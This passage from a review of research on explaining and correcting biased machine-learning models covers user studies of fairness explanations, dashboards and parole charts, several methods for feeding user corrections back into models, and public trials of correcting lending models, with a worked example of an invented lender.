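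One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words that had influenced the model. The researchers trained one model to use words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another to use words that indicate gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", as well as words such as "dance" and "engineering". They chose biographies for which both models made the same recommendation, so the groups differed only in the explanations.

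This design separates perceived fairness from actual fairness unusually well, because both models made exactly the same errors about the same women and men. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.53 and the one with gendered words 2.54. They were judging how the model reached its recommendations, which is a legitimate concern, but their ratings didn't measure who would be worse off.

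Gendered highlights also made people override the model more often. The difference from job-related highlights was 4.5 percentage points, according to a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*. The extra overrides did not improve accuracy:

| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Job-related words highlighted | 56.9% |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% |

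These differences are not statistically significant. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time, so participants in every group barely improved on the model's accuracy.

Without explanations, participants wrongly called 41.3% of women professors teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted gendered words halved this gap to 9.7 points and also narrowed the gap in the opposite error, calling a teacher a professor. Explanations that highlighted job-related words widened both gaps, because people became less willing to question recommendations that matched the stereotype.

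The gap can narrow without better judgement because people can exchange one kind of error for another. Suppose a set includes four female professors, and a participant who sees gendered highlights overrides two more recommendations that a woman is a teacher. One of the two women is a professor and the other is a teacher. The participant has corrected one error and made a new one, so accuracy stays the same, but the share of female professors mistaken for teachers falls by 25 percentage points. Schoeffer and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Participants with gendered highlights overrode more recommendations that women were teachers, both correct and incorrect, and mistook slightly more male professors for teachers.

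This makes the decisions fairer if fairness means equal error rates. However, people are no less likely to be misclassified overall, and the gap narrowed partly because male professors were treated worse. The narrowing also depended on the model's errors following the stereotype. Some of the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women, and people who overrode such a model in women's favour would widen the gap.

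People who thought the model was unfair overrode it more often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. Good and bad overrides increased in about the same proportion, so a low opinion of the model did not help people recognise its errors. Participants rated the model after finishing the task, so the correlation does not show whether the low opinion or the overriding came first.

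Highlighted gendered words show that a model may be relying on gender, but not whether a particular woman is a professor. Participants had to decide that from the rest of the biography, which they could read without any highlights.

### Finding the disadvantaged group

A dashboard can instead show directly how a model treats each group. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one called FairAware with help from human resources staff, and tested whether people without technical training could use it. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

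FairAware displays the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers generated records for 10,000 fictional candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency, so they knew the right answers. The dashboard gives four measures for each group:

- Group balance compares the group's rate of vacancy suggestions with the average rate.
- The impact ratio divides the group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
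- Consistency is the share of similar candidates who get the same result.
- What-if fairness shows how often changing a protected attribute, such as gender, would change the result.

It then combines them into an overall fairness score, and users can decide how much weight each measure gets.

Participants chose an attribute and named the group it disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the correct group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the attribute, such as gender, instead of the group. Most of the remaining 14 answers were too vague, and only four named the wrong group.

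Participants did much worse on a test of how well they understood the dashboard. Their median score was 39.6% after a tutorial but before the tasks, and 43.2% after the tasks. The test was difficult because six of its nine questions required written answers and almost three-quarters of the marks involved the overall fairness score, which is specific to FairAware. The result shows that many participants could not explain how the numbers they were using fitted together, but it does not mean that they understood only 40% of what they needed to know about bias.

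Scores on this test did not predict who found the disadvantaged group. Time spent on the tasks did, and successful participants were somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so people can find the right answer without understanding the measures. The dashboard is therefore useful for a first check, but it would be risky to rely on people who don't understand the measures to choose between them or justify a policy.

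People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the dashboard correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. An organisation could therefore easily pick a confident employee who misreads the results. The measures are confusing even for specialists. The paper defines an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but its discussion describes a high ratio as the sign of unfairness.

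Explaining the cause of a bias was harder than finding the affected group. One page of the dashboard showed how attributes were connected so that users could work out what else might have contributed to the bias. Only ten participants used it for the task it was designed for, and 16 called it the least helpful part. Seven called it the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for that task.

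Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short questions to such tools, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. If the user answers incorrectly, the tool can offer an explanation before they go on.

### Showing a model's bias beside each parole decision

Unlike FairAware's users, participants in an experiment by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*) made decisions about individuals, and they saw a model's bias while deciding.

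The 48 participants, all from the US, were split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers based the profiles on the COMPAS data but copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races, so that no group had a worse record than another. Each profile had a photograph from an unrelated public collection.

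Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with advice from an AI, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. A line on the chart showed how large the bias was and which race it harmed, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

The experiment used no real AI. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and balanced it so that it was right half the time for each race and sex. They generated the charts with random numbers, showing high bias in half the cases and low bias in the other half. This gave them close control over what participants saw, but because the advice was equally good for every group, participants had no actual bias to correct. The experiment tests whether a warning about bias changes people's behaviour, but cannot show whether they would correct a biased model's errors.

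For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and White prisoners, and between men and women, ignoring its direction. The average differences fell sharply:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial gap (points) | Sex gap (points) | Gap expected from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
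| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and a gap between races, measured without regard to which race it favors, shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Getting one more prisoner right in one group produces a gap of 25 points with four prisoners of each race, but about 6 points with 16 of each.

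The last column gives the average gap for an imaginary participant who has no bias and a 60% chance of getting each decision right, which is about how accurate the real participants were. The gaps in the experiment are no larger than these. This simple calculation suggests that the differing numbers of decisions could account for the whole decline, although Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from them.

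Two other results support the same conclusion. The charts showed only racial bias, but the gap between the sexes shrank just as much. Participants agreed with the advice about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%), although agreement could still have changed in particular cases.

Overall accuracy also stayed at about 60%. The researchers report that 63% of parole refusals were correct with the charts, compared with 45% when people decided alone. The 45% figure is odd because half the prisoners in each condition had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must have been right in more than half of their refusals. One possible reason is that the calculation gave a zero to people who refused nobody, which would happen more often in a set of eight.

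The charts did convey some information, as participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. But participants found the version with charts harder to use, with an average usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for advice alone. To find out whether such charts improve decisions, researchers would have to show participants in every condition the same number of cases and give them advice that is actually biased.

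### Showing inputs and showing disparities

Explanations did not lead to better decisions about loans or biographies. But most people who used FairAware identified the disadvantaged group, and Daish and colleagues report fairer parole decisions. Even if the doubts about the parole experiment are unfounded, these results don't contradict each other, because participants saw different kinds of information. The loan charts and highlighted words showed which inputs mattered to a prediction, while FairAware and the parole charts showed a difference between groups.

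For the invented lender, an officer could learn something different from each of these statements:

| Statement | What the officer learns | What the officer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| "Career break: −7 points relative to the average applicant" | What lowered this applicant's score | That the deduction affects women more |
| "Approval rates: men 60%, women 42%" | Which group does worse | Which input is responsible |
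| "Career breaks: men 10%, women 50%" | How the deduction could cause a gap | Whether people with career breaks repay less often |

People noticed direct bias more easily because a chart that shows gender lowering a score already identifies the group. If it shows a university or a career break instead, the reader has to connect that to gender. One participant in the loan experiment suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory.

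Goyal and colleagues came closest to combining all three kinds of information, and this produced the largest gain in parity of any disclosure they tested. Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest telling decision-makers directly how fair a system is to different groups. The loan results support the idea that this limits the harm from explanations, but not yet that it leads to better decisions than people make without explanations.

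One reason may be that people who know about a disparity still do not know which decisions to change. Participants in the loan experiment saw applicants one at a time and could not compare all the women whom the model had refused. A loan officer who learns that the lender approves too few women has the same problem. Approving every woman just below the cut-off would narrow the gap, but some of them might not be able to repay. To choose well, the officer needs evidence about each applicant that does not come from the model, such as an employer's reference or a record of rent payments.

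## How a user's correction changes the model

When a loan officer overrides a model's refusal, one applicant benefits, but the model will still refuse the next person with the same record. Researchers have looked for ways to feed people's objections back into the model. Changing the model affects everyone who applies later, including people whose cases the officer never saw.

### Explanatory debugging

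In explanatory debugging, the system explains a prediction, the user corrects the explanation, and the system updates itself and shows what changed. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) argue in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. They also argue that users should be able to correct the explanation directly and undo their corrections, and that the system should act on every correction and show even its small effects.

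They built a program called EluciDebug, which looks like an email inbox and sorts messages about hockey and baseball. It estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages on each topic:

probability of a word = (its starting count + times it appears) ÷ (all starting counts + all words in the topic's messages)

Each word's starting count is normally 1. A user who thinks a word should matter more can raise its count by dragging a bar upwards. Suppose the hockey messages contain 100 words, the program knows 50 different words, and "ice" appears three times. The probability of "ice" is then (1 + 3) ÷ (50 + 100), or 2.7%. Raising its starting count to 12 gives (12 + 3) ÷ (61 + 100), or 9.3%, so a message that mentions ice becomes more likely to go into the hockey folder. The program rescales the correction as the user labels more messages, so that new data do not dilute it.

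In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages. Forty saw explanations and could adjust words as well as label messages, and the other 37 could only label messages. The first group's classifiers averaged an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the second. People who saw explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of their understanding of how the classifier worked.

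But the people who could only label messages labelled 182 on average, compared with 47 for the other group. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier on the labels alone, using every word in the messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored 0.94 and the other group's scored 0.87. Correcting explanations seems most useful when examples are scarce.

Sorting sports messages also has an undisputed right answer, but users can disagree about what is fair, and the records they might use to resolve the disagreement may themselves be biased.

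*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews many other ways to build or repair models through explanations. The methods that researchers have applied to bias differ mainly in whether they change the training records, the training procedure, the finished model or a single prediction.

### Reversing a label

The simplest method changes the training records. Taka and colleagues used it in their loan study, in which members of the public marked decisions as fair or unfair:

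1. The model predicts the outcome of an application that has no recorded outcome.
2. If a user marks the decision as unfair, the researchers reverse the predicted outcome. If the user marks it as fair, they keep it.
3. They add the application and this label to the training records, balance the influence of new and old records, and train the model again.

Retraining on all participants' feedback raised the demographic parity ratio for gender only from 0.76 to 0.77.

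A reversed label records the user's objection but not the reason for it. Suppose an officer at the invented lender reverses the refusal of the woman who scored 62 because the officer objects to the deduction for her career break. The training data gain one more person with an income of 36, a career break and a good outcome. The next model might deduct less for career breaks, or it might keep the deduction and require less income from everyone.

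The new label may also be false. Taka and colleagues' model learned from records of payment difficulties, so reversing a refusal labels the applicant as someone who would have repaid without difficulty, although nobody knows this. Marking a decision as fair adds the model's own prediction to the data as if it were a real outcome, which can reinforce a bias that the user overlooked. One version of the method avoids this second problem by using only the decisions that people marked as unfair.

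### Changing a feature's weight

Users can make more specific corrections by saying how much each input should count. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan prototype that let users do this. In a model with a simple formula, the change takes effect immediately.

At the invented lender, an officer could set the weight of career breaks to zero. This would cut the gap between men's and women's average scores from 12 points to 8, the part that comes from income. But if the lender then refits the formula to its old records, a larger weight on income can reproduce part of the deduction, because income is correlated with career breaks. If the weight on income rises from 2 to 2.6, the gap rises to 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 points.

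| | Original formula | Career-break weight set to zero | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income weight | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Career-break weight | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | −25.8 |
| Men's average score | 79 | 80 | 78.2 |
| Women's average score | 67 | 72 | 67.8 |
| Gap | 12 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Woman with an income of 36 and a break | 62 (refused) | 72 (approved) | 67.8 (refused) |

The constant in the last column is based on the assumption that refitting returns the overall average score to 73. The woman in the bottom row is first approved for a loan and then refused again, even though career breaks no longer count. Her explanation would now give her income as the only reason for the refusal.

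The lender could avoid this by holding the income weight fixed too, or by not refitting at all. Either choice might make the formula worse at predicting the recorded outcomes, and the lender would have to decide whether those outcomes are reliable enough for the loss in accuracy to matter.

A weight also means different things in different models. Taka and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and entered users' preferences as its "feature weights". These weights affect how often XGBoost samples a feature when it builds its trees, not how many points the feature adds. A feature with a low weight can still have a large effect in the trees that use it.

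### Penalising reliance on a feature

Another approach leaves the records alone and changes what the training process tries to achieve. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training a model means finding the weights that minimise a quantity called the loss, which in their method is:

loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

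The first part penalises wrong answers. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the recorded outcome and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to outcome k.

The second part contains the user's correction, Aₙⱼ, which is 1 if the user has marked input j as irrelevant to case n and 0 otherwise. The fraction with the ∂ signs is the gradient for that input. This part therefore adds a penalty whenever a slight change to a marked input would affect the model's prediction. The last part is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights, θ, small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

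Ross and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square matched the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% when there were no squares. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did about as well as it had when there were no squares.

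The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-back records, but if those records contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, this check favours a model that uses the pattern. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the model does no better than guessing.

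The method can also help when nobody knows which inputs to mark. The program trains a series of models and penalises each new one for relying on the inputs that mattered most to its predecessors. An expert then chooses among them. In the digits test, accuracy returned to normal with the second model.

The squares were easy to deal with because nothing else in the pictures carried the same misleading information. If the invented lender penalised reliance on career breaks, training could shift the effect to income, just as refitting did. When Wang and colleagues penalised attributions to identity words in a hate-speech detector, one gap between groups narrowed but another widened.

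Gradients are also poorly suited to yes-or-no inputs. A network's output can be flat around both 0 and 1 but still be 10 points lower at 1. The gradient is then zero for every applicant, so the penalty has no effect on the 10-point deduction. A developer can detect the deduction by switching the input from 1 to 0 and comparing the two scores.

### Adding counterexamples

A correction to an explanation can also produce new training records. Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, start with a model trained on labelled records and a pool of unlabelled ones, then repeat these steps:

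1. The program selects the case in the pool that the model is least sure about.
2. The user checks the prediction. If it is wrong, the program adds the case to the training records with the correct label.
3. If the prediction is right, the user sees a SHAP explanation. The explanation is biased if being a woman counted towards a bad credit rating or being a man counted towards a good one.
4. If the explanation is biased, the program adds the case and a copy with the gender swapped and the same label. Otherwise, it adds only the case.
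5. The program retrains the model and shows the user how several fairness metrics have changed.

The swapped copy weakens the link between gender and the outcome, because the data now contain a man and a woman with identical records and labels.

Heidrich and colleagues ran 100 rounds on the German credit data, using a program in place of the user. The program knew the correct labels and flagged every biased attribution above a small threshold, which led to explanation corrections in about 30 rounds. They compared the result with reweighing, which gives some training records more influence to equalise the groups' outcomes. Amsterdam also tried reweighing on its welfare model.

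| | Original model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in bad credit ratings (points) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gap in false positive rates (points) | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Gap in true positive rates (points) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi did better than reweighing on every measure except the one reweighing is designed to equalise. But it is hard to tell how much of this came from correcting explanations, because every round also added a correctly labelled case, and the experiment had no version that added these cases without the swapped copies. The test set was also small. About 93 of its 300 people would have been women, so the fall from 8.9 points to 4.5 amounts to different ratings for about four women.

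The method may also narrow a gap without helping the people it is meant for. If gender contributed to a woman's bad rating, the program adds a man with the same record and the same bad rating. Her rating doesn't change, and the model may just rate men lower.

Heidrich and colleagues expect FairCaipi to fail on indirect bias because the protected attribute may not appear in the explanation. At the invented lender, where sex is not an input, there would never be anything to correct in step 3. A real user would also have to complete 100 rounds, and the researchers have not tested whether people would give feedback as good as the program's.

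### Adjusting words with written feedback

Some users find it easier to explain an objection in words. Majumder, He and McAuley (2023), in *InterFair*, let them do so for a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The model gives each word two scores between 0 and 1, one for its importance to the prediction and one for how much it reveals about gender. A user might write that "Angela Lindvall" is a woman's name. A language model, GPT-3, converts this comment into a value for each word it concerns, 1 for high or 0 for low, and the program updates the gender score:

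new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × user's value

If α is 0.5 and a name has a gender score of 0.3, the comment raises the score to 0.65. Before making the prediction again, the program reduces the influence of words that reveal a lot about gender, either with a simple threshold or by using gradients to adjust the model's internal activity for that biography.

Ten people used the system on 500 biographies in two settings. In the first, they had to reduce bias without changing the model's prediction. The researchers measured bias by testing how well a separate program could detect gender from the words the model relied on. The program's F1 score fell from 0.38 to 0.33 with the threshold and to 0.30 with gradients, while the model's accuracy stayed at 80.1%.

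In the second setting, users could also change predictions that seemed wrong. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 5 points, to 83.9% with the threshold and 85.2% with gradients. The gender scores were 0.38 and 0.33, respectively, so the threshold version did not reduce bias. The larger reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy therefore came from different settings. Part of the gain may reflect the users' own knowledge, since people can often tell someone's occupation from a biography.

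Majumder and colleagues did not measure group disparity or report errors by gender in either setting. A model can still misclassify female surgeons more often than male ones even when the words it relies on reveal less about gender.

Each correction also applies to only one biography. The model's weights never change and the program does not store the feedback, so users may have to repeat a comment whenever the problem recurs. GPT-3 can also misinterpret comments. In a separate test, it interpreted 72% of comments correctly when given 20 examples as guidance.

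Written feedback may still be worth the trouble for some users. In a pilot study, five people without technical training were confused about how changing the importance of individual words would reduce bias, and found it more natural to write comments. Five others who had taken a relevant course had no difficulty adjusting the importance of words.

### Editing a readable model

With a glass-box model, the user can change the calculation itself. GAM Changer is an interactive editor for models such as explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve per input. A user can select part of a curve and move or flatten it, and the model uses the new curve without retraining.

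Because the other curves stay the same, the developer can calculate exactly how an edit will affect each applicant. At the invented lender, flattening the career-break curve has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so the gap falls to 8 points and stays there. But the edit does not correct the records, so if the lender trains a new model on them next year, the deduction will probably return unless someone repeats the edit.

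Neural networks have no such curves to edit. Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues (2025), in *FairLoop*, use a decision tree as a go-between:

1. The program trains a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions.
2. The user removes an unfair branching point, or has the program rebuild that part of the tree without the protected attribute.
3. The edited tree assigns new labels to all the training records.
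4. The program trains the network further on these labels and produces a new tree for the user to inspect.

This lets the user remove a protected attribute from some decisions and keep it in others. In the paper's simulated cancer-screening process, gender helps to determine whether a patient gets prostate or breast screening, which is reasonable, but it also causes some women to be refused screening. The user can delete the rule behind these refusals and still let gender affect which type of screening a patient gets.

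FairLoop's tree only approximates the network, so it may miss an unfair rule that the network uses. When the tree relabels the records, the network also learns the tree's mistakes, including ones unrelated to fairness.

Möhrlein and colleagues have not yet run a user study. Their tool has no fairness metrics, so users can judge the result only by looking at the new tree. If the unfair rule no longer appears there, the network may have stopped using it, or the tree may have failed to capture it.

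### Removing features inside a network

The methods described so far work with inputs that people can recognise, such as words or income. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the unit is hard to correct. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that responds to words about nursing.

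Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use such features in a method called SHIFT:

1. The program estimates how much switching off each feature would affect the classifier's accuracy, and selects the most influential ones.
2. A person looks at texts that strongly activate each selected feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
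4. If necessary, the developer retrains the classifier on the original training data with those features still switched off.

They tested it on biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Of the 67 features that the program selected, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant.

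Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger models. These are the results of SHIFT for Pythia-70M, the small model in the original test, and for Gemma-2-2B:

| | Correct profession | Gender signal (50% means none) | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-70M** | | | |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
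| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| Features removed | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| Removed and retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |

The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On the small model, removing features solved most of the problem. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed almost all of the gender signal, but the classifier still got the profession wrong for more than half of one group. The classifier seems to have largely stopped using gender but started choosing one of the two professions too often, which retraining corrected.

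Yin and colleagues also developed a faster way to find the influential features, using a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. After retraining, the results were about as good as SHIFT's. Simpler methods also did well on Gemma-2-2B. A classifier trained on a few autoencoder features, without anyone removing the irrelevant ones, reached 87.5% for the worst-served group.

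The biographies are a favourable test because every profession label was correct. Only the combination of gender and profession was misleading, so retraining on the same labels was safe. If a lender's records contain biased decisions, a model retrained on them could learn the same bias through the remaining features.

The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which is expensive to train and does not capture all of the model's internal activity. A person can't review the activity that no feature describes. In Marks and colleagues' tests, the features left 1 to 15% of the variation in that activity unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which analyses the same kind of biography classifier with more specialised autoencoders, also identifies places where activity outside the known features affects the result.

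### What to measure after a correction

An explanation can improve much more than the decisions do. In both corrected versions of the lender's formula, career breaks have an attribution of zero, yet the gap is 8 points in one and 10.4 in the other. An explanation can also look cleaner because the explanation method no longer detects the bias, as may happen with FairLoop's trees. So every correction, and every later retraining, calls for a new set of measurements on records that the user did not correct:

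| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Approval rates for each group | A proxy feature has replaced the one that the user removed |
| Number of people in each group who gain or lose approval | The gap has narrowed only because the better-off group does worse |
| True and false positive rates for each group | One kind of error has replaced another |
| The same figures for other protected attributes | A correction for sex has harmed an ethnic or age group |
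| The same figures for several models trained without the correction | The improvement is no larger than random variation |

The number of people who gain or lose from a correction is easy to overlook. If a correction lowered the lender's approval rate for men from 60% to 55% and left women's at 42%, the demographic parity ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.76, but no more women would get loans.

If a gap remains, a new Shapley split will show which inputs now account for it. After the lender refits its formula, the whole 10.4-point gap comes from income. An officer who saw only that career breaks had disappeared from the explanations would not know to look at income.

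Accuracy is harder to interpret. Möhrlein and colleagues point out that a fairer model can appear less accurate when the original records are biased. But a drop in accuracy could also mean that the correction removed useful information. A lender can partly settle which explanation is right by checking whether applicants approved only by the corrected model repay their loans.

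## Trials in which users corrected models

Researchers have tested most methods for correcting models on simulated users or a handful of people. In a few larger trials, they asked members of the public to correct lending models. Almost all of this work comes from one team at Fujitsu and two British universities, so it reflects that team's choices about what to show users and how to measure the results.

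### What loan applicants wanted to see

Nakao and colleagues first held online workshops with 12 people who had applied for loans: five in the UK, four in Japan and three in the US. The participants discussed four invented applications. In the British and American versions, a model had approved Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score who wanted a small loan for a used car, but rejected Jennifer Clary, whose details were almost the same. It had also rejected Sadia Mohammed, who had a part-time job and a low credit score, and approved Kwame Odejima, although his application looked risky.

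Participants wanted to know which facts the model used and how much each counted, and they often feared that it also used facts they couldn't see. They also wanted to compare similar applicants who had received different decisions, and to change the weights. They thought AI could reduce human bias but that some borderline cases needed a person's judgement.

The researchers built a prototype based on these requests. It listed applications, with the model's decision and confidence for each. When a user opened one, a bar chart showed the weight of each input and a plot showed similar applicants. Users could mark the decision as fair or unfair, ask for a person to review it, or drag a bar to change a weight. They could not see how their changes would affect other applicants.

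### Changing weights without seeing the effect

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the invented lender's formula does, then converts the total into a probability of approval. The researchers trained it on real loan decisions from a financial company, without adding any bias to the data. Ordinary training still widened the gap between foreigners and citizens: foreigners' approval rate was 0.854 times that of citizens in the company's 1,000 decisions, but 0.718 times in the model's.

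In the online study, 388 people each spent 20 minutes with 300 applications. Most lived in Europe, and more than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics. The researchers asked them to consider whether the decisions were fair, but did not tell them about the nationality gap.

Participants called decisions about foreigners unfair more often than decisions about citizens (24% of judgements compared with 16%). But most of their 2,637 objections were not about rejected foreigners:

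| Share of all objections | Approved applicants | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 57.6% | 20.1% |
| Foreigners | 7.9% | 14.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the objections were to approvals, partly because the model approved more citizens to begin with and partly because of how people judged fairness. They most often mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan. If the company had reversed every decision that someone called unfair, it would mostly have refused people it had approved, and the gap would have narrowed largely because fewer citizens got loans.

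The researchers instead used the changes that 230 people had made to the weights, each for about four applications. Pooling everyone's changes raised the nationality ratio from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the four-fifths threshold.

A lender could not use the pooled result as a model, despite what looks like a clear success. The researchers averaged the weights that people suggested for each application and rescored that application with them. Applications for which nobody suggested changes kept the original weights. Two applicants with identical records could therefore get different scores because reviewers had opened only one of their files. At the invented lender, this would be like removing the deduction for one woman's career break and keeping it for another's.

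To see how each person's feedback would affect a whole model, the researchers averaged that person's weights across applications and used the averages for every applicant. Of the 230 people, 115 raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average. One might expect an even split if people changed weights at random, although the increases were larger than the decreases.

The people who raised the ratio differed from those who lowered it in how they weighted credit risk, joint mortgages and the type of loan, but not significantly in how they weighted nationality. Someone who changes the weight of a joint mortgage may not know that this affects foreigners, so a higher ratio is weak evidence that the person had found the bias and meant to correct it. Nakao and colleagues did not report whether the corrected models were less accurate than the original, which was already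 weak, with a balanced accuracy of 62% compared with 50% for guessing.

### Differences between countries

Nakao and colleagues also tested whether culture affected people's judgements. They used Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate countries on six dimensions, including uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous or unfamiliar situations) and indulgence (how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves). They assigned each participant the scores of their country and divided participants into high and low groups on each dimension.

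People from countries with high uncertainty avoidance called an average of 7.4 decisions unfair, compared with 4.5 for people from other countries. People from low-indulgence countries also averaged 7.4, compared with 5.5 for people from high-indulgence countries. The high-uncertainty-avoidance and low-indulgence groups also raised the nationality ratio most, to 0.888, when the researchers pooled their weights. All 12 groups raised the ratio, but three fell just short of 0.8.

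Five of the 18 comparisons of fairness judgements were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. This is modest evidence that a company might get different corrections in different countries. But the comparisons overlap, because the same people are grouped on every cultural dimension. Participants from Portugal, for example, are in both the high uncertainty avoidance group and the low indulgence group. Countries also differ in many ways besides culture, including how their banks lend, and 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe.

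### A tool for loan officers and data scientists

Bank staff might make better corrections than the public because they know more about lending. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed a tool called FairHIL with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank in Italy. The tool lets staff investigate a model or its training data but not correct either; the researchers considered correction outside the project's scope. One loan officer asked whether they could simply remove gender.

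The two professions had different ideas of fairness. Loan officers talked mostly about whether similar applicants got the same answer and whether each could afford the loan. One said that knowing customers personally in a small-town branch gave him or her information that a model lacks. Data scientists preferred to compare groups, partly because they saw no objective way to decide which applicants were similar. Both considered it unfair to use gender or citizenship, but they disagreed about age. Young people often have no credit history, and an older person may have a long repayment term.

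FairHIL shows the results for groups and combinations of groups, lets users compare individual applicants, and draws a graph of how the inputs seem to influence each other. Data scientists can choose from five fairness metrics, while loan officers see only the difference in approval rates. Users can also define their own measure, which loan officers wanted so that they could calculate affordability.

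In one-hour sessions, eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried the tool and generally found it useful. The researchers did not test whether anyone correctly identified a bias. Four of the eight loan officers had trouble with the idea of a sensitive feature, and people who misunderstood it often took it to mean any input that mattered to the decision. Another loan officer said the graph confirmed an existing belief that age mattered more than gender or citizenship. A program infers such graphs from the data and can get them wrong, so the tool could strengthen a mistaken belief.

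### Marking decisions as fair or unfair

Taka and colleagues also worked with members of the public, but used a more complex model. They trained XGBoost on 70,000 loan records with 49 features, including gender, age and marital status. In their first study, 58 people without a background in AI had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 new applications and mark decisions as fair or unfair. Participants could also say how much each feature should count, and 49 people did. They did not see how their feedback changed the model.

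Afterwards, the researchers retrained the model on everyone's feedback in three ways. They used all the fair and unfair labels, only the unfair ones, or all the labels together with people's preferred weights. They then tested each model on 30,000 other applications:

| | Original model | All labels | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity ratio (1 is equal)** | | | | |
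| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| **Equal opportunity difference (0 is equal)** | | | | |
| Gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
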